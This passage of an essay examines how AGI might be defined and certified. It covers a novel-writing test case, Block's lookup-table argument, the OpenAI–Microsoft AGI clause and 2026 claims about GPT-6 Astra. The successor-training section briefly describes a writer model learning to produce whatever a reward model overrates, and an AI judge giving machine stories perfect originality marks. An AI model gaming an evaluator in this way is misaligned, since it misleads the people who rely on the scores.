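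A better reason to single out the novel is that writing one requires several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues use short puzzles to test whether a system understands other minds. In one, Mary takes a can of Pringles to the cashier, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. A novelist has to keep track, over 100,000 words, of what a dozen characters know about each other and what the reader knows that they don't.

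But people can check much of this, such as whether a character acts on something she couldn't have known, or whether someone correctly predicted how a real person would behave. The test case must therefore be able to keep track of what characters know and predict how people behave. It probably lacks judgement where there is no score, such as knowing which scene to cut or what to leave unsaid.

That kind of judgement is valuable outside fiction too. Employers pay well for strategy, management and the choice of research questions, although all three are hard to check. A company that enters a new market finds out within ten years whether it made money there, but never how it would have done if it had stayed out. A laboratory can more easily check whether an experiment worked than whether the question was worth asking. A machine that can't tell a good chapter from a merely competent one might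 also be bad at telling an important research question from a dull one.

People who do well in one broad mental ability tend to do well in the others, as Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about general intelligence in AI has largely ignored psychologists' work.

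Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. In 2003, a program of about 960 lines scored above the human average on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. A comment on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* says, about definitions of AGI, that these abilities have turned out to be easier to separate in AI than expected.

Researchers could test whether failure at novels predicts failure at management by training one model to write better fiction and checking whether its business decisions or choice of research questions also improved. If they didn't, failure at novels would be much weaker evidence that a system would fail at other work. Comparing many models wouldn't be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which a variety of AI abilities rose with the amount of computing used in training, so the models that write better novels might manage better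 simply because they used more computing in training.

### The case against requiring it

Most people can't write a good novel, yet people are the standard example of general intelligence. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that requiring a system to do everything that any human can do demands genius, even though it sounds like a requirement for ordinary human ability. It proposes calling a system that can match the smartest people at everything "artificial superintelligence" and keeping "AGI" for something closer to the average person.

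This is a good reason to stop requiring a good novel, but the test case might still fail by the standard of the average person. Ordinary people do many things that aren't scored, such as consoling friends, telling jokes and deciding when a child is old enough to walk to school alone. If the test case couldn't do these things, it would fall short of the average person for reasons unrelated to literary talent.

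An adult who has never written a novel is also different from a machine that can't learn to write one. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, drew a similar distinction in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*: we call a child intelligent because she can learn, and an expert intelligent because she can already solve hard problems. If a system can't write a good novel now but could after some practice, it is like most adults. If no amount of practice would help, the gap is more serious, although nobody knows how many adults could write a good novel after 20 years of trying.

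Another objection is that a single gap doesn't make a system narrow. Unlike Deep Blue, the test case can do nearly everything else. How much the gap should count depends on how evaluators combine scores. Fourati objects to the ordinary average used in the psychometric definition because it lets great strength in one ability hide a complete lack of another. He uses a more general formula for *n* abilities with scores *s*:

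combined score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + ... + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* penalise weak abilities more heavily. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1, using the geometric mean when *p* is 0 because the formula doesn't work there. By this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%, mostly because each scored zero for at least one ability.

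Suppose a system scores 100 for every ability except literary writing, for which it scores 10. Its combined score depends on both *p* and the number of abilities on the list:

| Way of combining the scores | 10 abilities | 100 abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 91 | 99 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 79 | 98 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 53 | 92 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 10 |

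Fourati penalises weak abilities because mental abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine that is only as powerful as its weakest part allows. This is a good argument for penalising a system with no long-term memory. But a novel is a product of mental abilities, and other abilities don't depend on writing one, so someone who can't write novels may have no trouble with anything else. The engine comparison applies to the system in the test case only if the judgement that system lacks is also needed for other work.

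The choice of the novel may also reflect what people admire. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher Gallie's idea of an "essentially contested concept", a term that both describes and praises, so that people can agree on the facts and still disagree about when to use it. "Intelligence" has some of these features. The people who argue about AGI in print are writers, and may value novels more than other people do. Making a good garden, sermon or half-time team talk also requires judgement, with no score to go by. If a system could do all of these and failed only at novels, it would be hard to explain why the novel should decide whether it is AGI. A system that failed at all of them would have a much larger gap, and the novel would just be a convenient example of it.

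Waiting for a good novel could also delay calling a system AGI until long after the name was useful. Another reader of the LessWrong essay points to a chart on an AI Impacts page, in which the first system to reach human level at everything is already far above human level at most things. The system in the test case fits this pattern. If people call it AGI only once it can write well, the announcement will come too late to warn anyone about the system's effects on jobs or security.

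### Definition or evidence

Much of this disagreement comes from using the novel in two ways. If writing a good novel is part of the definition of AGI, a system that can't write one isn't AGI, whatever else it can do. But if the novel is only a way to check for the abilities that define AGI, more direct evidence that a system has those abilities matters more than its failure to write one.

Aguilera Briones similarly argues that people who think the demanding definitions set the bar in the wrong place may be right, but that testing the system can't settle which definition to use. If the definition requires the ability to write a good novel, a system that can't write one isn't AGI, even if it manages companies brilliantly.

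If the novel is only evidence, the strength of that evidence can be estimated. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can manage a company well. She also thinks that 60% of systems that can manage a company could write a good novel, compared with 10% of those that can't. If the system then fails to write one, the chance that it can manage falls to:

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

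If a system can write a good novel, the chance that it is also a good manager rises to about 86%. The percentages here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But even with a fairly strong link between the two abilities, a system that cannot write a good novel has nearly a one in three chance of being a good manager. It would make more sense to let the system manage several companies for a few years and compare them with similar companies run by people.

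I think the novel is more useful as evidence.

 As part of a definition it settles only what people call the machine, while as evidence it tells evaluators which abilities to test next.

### Whether the test case could exist

The description of the test case may contradict itself. Anyone can check whether a novel sells 100,000 copies or wins at least 92 of 194 blind comparisons with human novels. If that makes winning the comparisons a scorable task, the system can do it, and so passes about the best test of a good novel that evaluators could run. Its novels could then be bad only in some way the readers couldn't detect, for example if people didn't want to read them in fifty years.

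The contradiction disappears if "without appeal to taste" excludes the readers' taste as well as the vote counter's. The test case can then no longer produce a best-seller to order, because that depends on the buyers' taste, but it can still do the bookkeeping, welding and proofs. It can also pass the Turing test, since a judge's guess about which player is the machine is either right or wrong.

Even on this stricter reading, the test case might be able to fix its own weakness by training a successor:

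1. It collects readers' opinions of many novels and drafts.
2. It trains a model to predict those opinions, and checks the predictions against readers whose opinions it held back.
3. It trains a successor to write novels that the model expects readers to like.
4. It shows some of the new novels to new readers, corrects the model and repeats the process.

Although taste in books is subjective, a prediction of whether a reader will like a book can be checked against her actual opinion. Training the model to make these predictions is therefore a task that can be scored. The model would also save a great deal of reading, because it could reject most drafts before anyone spent nearly seven hours on one.

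Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed models of human approval for a different purpose, to keep AI systems within what people want. Developers could train these models on news, history, fiction, advice columns and law, and use crowd-sourced challenges to find their weak points. In his talk, he added that such a model could predict whether people would broadly approve, broadly disapprove or be divided. When he presented his ideas at DeepMind, Shane Legg remarked on the common assumption that a superintelligence would lack common sense. Drexler also found this assumption a little strange, and it may be just as strange to assume that a superintelligence would lack taste.

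One reply is that success at scorable research doesn't necessarily produce taste. The successor might learn to write whatever the model overrates, much as an AI judge has given machine-written stories perfect marks for originality. Lay readers and experts also want different things, so somebody has to decide whose opinions to use, and that decision can't be scored. AI research includes other decisions that can't be scored, such as which of a hundred possible experiments is worth running. "Every scorable task" therefore leaves out part of AI research, and the successor may need that part.

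But human novelists also learn from other people's books, from editors and from readers, so the information needed to develop taste seems to be available. Fine-tuning on good prose, without scoring its quality, has already improved machine writing in short passages. Anyone who thinks the test case could never produce a good novelist has to explain why the same information would be useless to it.

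An experiment could help decide between these views. Evaluators would give a system that is very good at scorable research a fixed budget to train a writer, with no person choosing among the drafts. They would then show the novels to experts whose opinions played no part in the training. If these experts liked the novels more as training went on, that would support the successor argument. If only the readers used in training liked them more, the writer would have learned to please those readers without learning to write well. The test case is coherent either way, but the first result would suggest that it describes a temporary stage.

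Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", a system that can do all of AI research and development without people and so create much more advanced systems. They think Recursive AI could arrive before or after AGI. If it arrived first, it could excel at AI research but still lack some ordinary human abilities, at least until it built a successor.

### Whether the system must be one mind

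If a system builds a successor that writes a good novel, the original system still hasn't written one. Whether the success counts depends on whether "the system" means one program or everything it can build.

Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" model supports the broader reading. He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. Together they could eventually do everything that people can do, even if no single one could. In his example, a translation service would do better with extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but it would still only turn text in one language into text in another, and it wouldn't need any goals of its own.

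One of the services develops new services. If a hospital wants to transcribe conversations in a rare dialect and no existing service can do it, the development service collects recordings, then trains, tests and delivers a transcriber. The transcriber may never learn anything else, but the collection of services has gained an ability. In Drexler's talk, the word "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

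This answers part of MIRI's objection to "Kludge AI", because Drexler's collection can build a program to solve an unfamiliar problem. The collection might still be slower than a single mind at applying something learned in one field to a problem in another, because someone or something has to notice the connection.

If the system being tested is such a collection, it has no service that writes good novels. If the development service can build one when a customer asks, the gap is no more serious than the missing dialect. If it can't, the collection isn't fully comprehensive. But Drexler describes AI services as approaching complete coverage, and his model doesn't specify how small the gap must be before the collection counts as general.

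Some definitions of AGI can be met by a collection of AI systems, while others require a single system. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", and the AI Impacts question about occupations allows a different machine for each one. Cotra's milestone is explicitly a population of systems. The psychometric definition requires one AI to have the whole range of abilities, and a Turing test examines one participant in a conversation.

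The boundary between one system and many is also unclear in practice. A single language model can translate, write programs and summarise reports, but its harness may connect it to a search engine and other models. After language models had spread, Drexler wrote a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which he said he thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had developed very differently from anything he had expected.

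### Block's lookup table

The definitions under which the test case counts as AGI are based on what a system can do. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone can't show that something is intelligent.

Block imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

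Block compares a machine that repeats what someone else worked out to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until someone discovers his method. Block denies intelligence only to this kind of machine. He doesn't require a machine to think like a human, and he accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

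The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) also concludes that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. Requiring the machine to avoid such enormous searches would add a condition on how it works inside, and Block set out to prove that the definition needs such a condition.

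A defender of the behavioural definitions can accept Block's argument. By "intelligence" Block means something like having thought or reason, whereas most definitions of AGI are about what a system can do. A lookup table that could run a chip plant would replace the plant's workers just as a thinking machine would. DeepMind's levels and OpenAI's charter are meant to capture this kind of ability, so Block's argument doesn't count against them, though it does count against treating a high score as proof that a machine thinks.

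The size of the table also makes memorisation a poor explanation of the test case. At the same rate, a 40-hour week of conversation would have 10^60,000 possible versions. The test case would also have to solve problems nobody has solved, such as finding the first proof of a theorem, and programmers can't store an answer nobody knows. The table could contain such an answer by pure luck, as Block points out, but no evaluator needs to worry about that.

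A smaller version of the problem is common. Developers sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in a test. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the test questions or using different ones of the same kind, since a system that has only memorised the answers should then do much worse.

Block also distinguishes the capacity to behave intelligently from the disposition to do so, because an intelligent machine might be programmed to believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. Similarly, a system that produces only bad novels may be able to write good ones but not do so because its developers trained it to be cautious and inoffensive. Before concluding that it can't write a good novel, evaluators should try different instructions and, if possible, further training.

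## Who certifies AGI, and how the claims of 2026 fare

A verdict on AGI can determine who may use a technology and who gets paid for it. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave it commercial rights that would end when OpenAI reached AGI, so someone had to judge when that had happened.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing but didn't want to change its focus by building a product, so it chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording of this arrangement over the next seven years.

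VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the charter's definition. Microsoft's licences would not cover an AGI system. The charter's wording is so open that the board had a lot of freedom in deciding. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the strength of one high-performing model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*).

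In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, so the profit test was a condition on top of the charter's wording. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

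The $100 billion figure was based on what the investors could claim, not on an estimate of what an intelligent machine would earn. In effect, it stopped OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before its technology could earn enough to pay the early investors in full, which is a reasonable thing for an investor to ask for.

### What a profit threshold measures

A profit test is much easier to settle than a test of "most economically valuable work", because nobody has to decide whether a machine does a job such as nursing well enough. Companies already keep accounts, auditors check them, and courts are used to disputes about them.

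The reported wording is less clear than it looks because it refers to the ability to generate profits. Once the profits have been earned, an accountant can confirm that the systems had this ability. Before then, someone has to forecast sales and costs, and the two companies could easily produce different forecasts. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, also ask what it would mean for an AI to "generate" a profit, and whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value.

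If profit only means income minus costs, they point out, a company that stays profitable will eventually reach the threshold. A company that makes $10 billion a year from one narrow product gets to $100 billion in ten years, even if the product never improves.

A very general system can also fail the test. Suppose a company sells $200 billion of machine work a year and spends $190 billion supplying it. It reaches the threshold in ten years. If a rival launches an equally good system and competition cuts the company's income to $191 billion for the same work, reaching the threshold from zero would take 100 years. The company's system can do the same tasks in both cases. Profit depends on prices and competition as well as ability, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how many kinds of task the system can do.

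Fletcher and Khan add that a threshold in a contract changes what the parties want, even when the technology stays the same. It might reward them for postponing AGI or for being vague about what a system can do. Others may want a ruling that AGI has already arrived. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two of its variants were already a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, those models would presumably have fallen outside Microsoft's licences.

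### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone. It would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement described the panel only as verifying OpenAI's declarations, so OpenAI could apparently avoid a verdict by not declaring AGI.

The agreement also made the verdict less important. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models released after AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

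The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel was independent. The article also noted that both chief executives had been dismissive about AGI that year. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called it "not a super useful term", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had described claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Many people, including Cotra, avoid the term, but OpenAI and Microsoft had made payments depend on it.

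In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Neither this statement nor the October announcement gave the definition's wording or said whether it still included the $100 billion.

Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April without mentioning AGI at all.

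| Terms that depended on AGI in October 2025 | Terms announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | A non-exclusive licence to models and products until 2032 |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's programming interface through Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Payments until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap |
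| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Not mentioned |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Not mentioned |

Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder reported outright that it was gone. This is hard to doubt for the payments and the cloud rights, but the last two rows are less certain. Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents don't say whether the panel still has any function, or why the companies changed the terms. Neither company has said that it found the clause unworkable, though that would be a natural conclusion.

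OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite the clause when it stopped suiting them, but a country that puts another organisation's definition of AGI into its laws may have no say when that organisation revises it. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive only 1.12% of global AI investment. These countries mostly use definitions and tests written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones thinks each country should be able to examine an imported definition, challenge it and refuse later changes, but doesn't think every country should write its own.

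### DAF-AGI: auditing the definition

Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for checking a definition before anyone relies on it, called the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI, or DAF-AGI. An evaluator rates the definition high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent people could apply it and agree on the result.
- **Generality:** it requires ability across very different fields, or on tasks the system was not prepared for, and nobody can pick the fields after seeing the results.
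- **Autonomy:** it specifies whether the system must act on its own or may wait for instructions.
- **Standard:** it specifies what the system has to match, such as which people and at which tasks.
- **Stability:** results remain comparable over time, including after revisions.

The evaluator then asks who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may revise the definition. The evaluator doesn't rate these answers. A company can write an excellent definition that would also make it richer, and Aguilera Briones wants readers to see both facts without letting one offset the other. For the same reason, the evaluator never adds up the five ratings.

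| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

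Only the definition in the top row could confirm the claim that AI was already AGI by 2025 because it beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. DAF-AGI also shows why that claim sounds stronger than it is. Like the psychometric definition, the claim compares AI with a well-educated adult, but the definition requires a system to match that adult across the whole range of mental abilities, not just at many tasks. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can settle whether the claim is true until its supporters say which tasks count and who decides.

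Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one author gave all the ratings and that nobody has tested whether other evaluators would give the same ones. Some of the ratings look debatable. The psychometric definition gets "high" for testability, although Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. Chollet's definition also gets "high", because anyone can run the ARC puzzles and obtain the same score. But it has no cut-off, so two evaluators could agree on the score and still disagree about whether a system is AGI, which is the question the framework is supposed to help with.

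The questions about who gains from a verdict and who certifies it are more useful than the ratings, because people can usually answer them from public documents. Under the original clause, OpenAI wrote the definition, stood to gain from the verdict and certified the result. The 2025 agreement moved part of the certification outside the company. That went further than OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous abilities, which, according to Aguilera Briones, leave the final decision inside each company. But the public still couldn't inspect the full contract or appeal a verdict.

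### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era". He thought people might later see this period as the time when AGI was created, perhaps with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that "AGI has arrived."

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, so there is nothing for DAF-AGI to rate, but its other questions still apply. Brockman's company sells Astra and Huang's sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so both had something to gain. That is a good reason to look at results that other people can check, though it doesn't make either man wrong.

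AGI Society made such a comparison on 10 September, setting Astra's published results beside tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, from Turing's game to Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks. It stressed that none of these tests is generally accepted. Astra's results were impressive but uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it scored 57.2% with tools.

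For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society lists evidence from earlier GPT models rather than Astra. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to originate something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. Newer models often do at least as well as older ones, but Astra did worse than its predecessor on ordinary office documents, so results for earlier models are only a rough guide.

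A similar problem affects OpenAI's most striking announcement of that month, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations for fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form a computer could check. Mathematicians had yet to examine the proof independently when AGI Society wrote. Even if it is correct, it is mainly evidence about the internal model, and Brockman's remark was about Astra. Someone who treats everything OpenAI has built as one system, as Drexler's collection of services would allow, could still count the proof.

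### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

The result that best supports the AGI claims comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest edition of Chollet's puzzles. In earlier editions, the solver saw a few pairs of grids. This one puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment without written instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves and plan its actions.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, did its own evaluation of Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests.

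The difference matters because each environment takes many steps. Suppose an agent discovers on its tenth move that touching a blue square opens a door. The agent can use the discovery on its eleventh move if the harness passes on its reasoning. With only a record of what happened, it may have to work this out again, and may get it wrong.

The standard score is better for comparing models, since every model gets the same treatment, while the adapter's score shows what Astra can do with suitable software. The adapter also arguably makes the comparison with humans more equal, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Critics can reply that if a system needs its maker's software to remember its own reasoning, the software deserves some of the credit. Both sides could accept the statement that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, and the adapter needs mentioning because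 the standard score is 37 points lower.

ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is relevant to Chollet's definition, which rewards learning from little experience. But the action count covers only experience within the test, not what the model learned in training.

ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, and it warned that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI. Such a score shows that a system can learn a certain kind of puzzle quickly, but not that it can run a hospital ward or keep a client's accounts for a year.

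### The arguments for and against

Supporters can say that critics have no easy objections left. For years, people attributed the success of language models to the huge amount of text they had read, but Astra did well on a test designed so that this reading wouldn't help. It also did well at mathematics and using a computer. No earlier machine has combined such different abilities at this level, and a single narrow skill can't explain them all.

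Some supporters think AGI arrived well before Astra. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in Nature in February 2026 that the models of the time already had general intelligence. They reasoned that we don't expect a person to be perfect or to know every field before we call them generally intelligent, so we shouldn't expect it of a machine. This is a strong reply to anyone who points to a single embarrassing mistake. It is weaker against someone who uses OpenAI's charter, because that standard concerns work, and a machine can be generally intelligent in Chen's sense and still do bookkeeping badly. The argument also doesn't help to show that Astra crossed a threshold in September, since it counts Astra's predecessors as generally intelligent too.

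The philosopher Edward Feser has replied to the Nature argument. He has long held that imitating intelligent behaviour, however well, is not the same as being intelligent, because the symbols inside a computer have only the meaning people give them. He goes further than Block, who denied intelligence to only one kind of machine. If Feser is right, no score could show that a computer is intelligent. His objection matters to anyone who uses "AGI" to mean a mind, but, like Block's, it doesn't affect definitions based on what a system can do.

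Critics who accept such definitions object on more practical grounds that Astra still fails too often. Brockman had earlier talked about AI that could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra appears to fall short of that standard in OpenAI's own results, which show it missing 27% of the marks on OSWorld 2.0 and 59% on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows. In Brockman's defence, people who build tests choose hard tasks so that scores leave room for improvement, and a system might fail half of such a test yet still manage most of an ordinary working day. But he would need other evidence to show this, probably from tests of paid work, where no system has yet shown anything close to full coverage.

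Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. The bet dates from 2024, so he didn't make up the tasks after seeing Astra. The tasks are very demanding, and a system that can't do the eight the bet requires could still reasonably count as AGI under a more modest definition. But the bet provides a written test, which Huang did not offer.

On this evidence, Brockman and Huang are probably wrong under the charter's definition. They may be right under a looser one, such as DeepMind's "Emerging AGI", but ChatGPT already met that in 2023.

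### Errors in certifying AGI

With enough definitions, almost any capable system will satisfy at least one. Suppose there are eight, and a system has a 20% chance of meeting each. If the chances were independent, it would have an 83% chance of meeting at least one (1 − 0.8⁸). Real definitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a company that picks its definition after seeing the results still has a large advantage. Critics, likewise, can nearly always find a definition that the system fails.

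Changing the standard is legitimate when a test no longer distinguishes between systems. ARC's developers replaced the first edition with a harder one and explained why, as responsible test-makers should. But scores from different editions can't be compared directly. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second edition, and subtracting that from Astra's score on the third wouldn't measure progress. It is a mistake to apply a new standard to a result that people already know, or to drop the old one without saying so. Publishing the results under both standards would let readers see whether the system or the test had changed.

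Good results in one area can also be mistaken for general ability. Fletcher and Khan point out that Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any human for at least a decade, and nobody calls it AGI. The mistake is more tempting when the skill is impressive. They report that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some models have already reached a kind of AGI, noting that Claude could write code about as well as her company's top engineers. That is strong evidence of programming ability but very little evidence of ability in other work, such as nursing.

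A company that tries several harnesses and reports only the best score will overstate what its model can do, even if the harnesses are equally good. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The company can avoid this by choosing the harness on practice tasks, then running the real test once.

The hardest error to avoid is letting an interested party certify the result, because nearly everyone who knows enough to judge AGI has some interest in the answer. It could affect AI companies' finances and their critics' reputations. Aguilera Briones has an interest too, and discloses that the author's career would benefit if governments adopted these ideas.

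One solution is to use judges who care more about the work than about the verdict. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if an employer hires it for a job after seeing its work, without knowing it is an AI. He would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The employer has a good reason to judge carefully, since she will be paying for the work. Anthropic would still profit from a favourable verdict, so somebody else should choose the jobs and count the passes.

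Another solution is to have opponents choose the judges together, as Marcus and Brundage agreed to do. The opponents don't have to be neutral, because each can reject a judge who seems likely to favour the other. OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposing interests in an early declaration of AGI, and might have appointed a fair panel for the same reason. But they never published the names of its members, and the April 2026 terms left the panel with little to decide.
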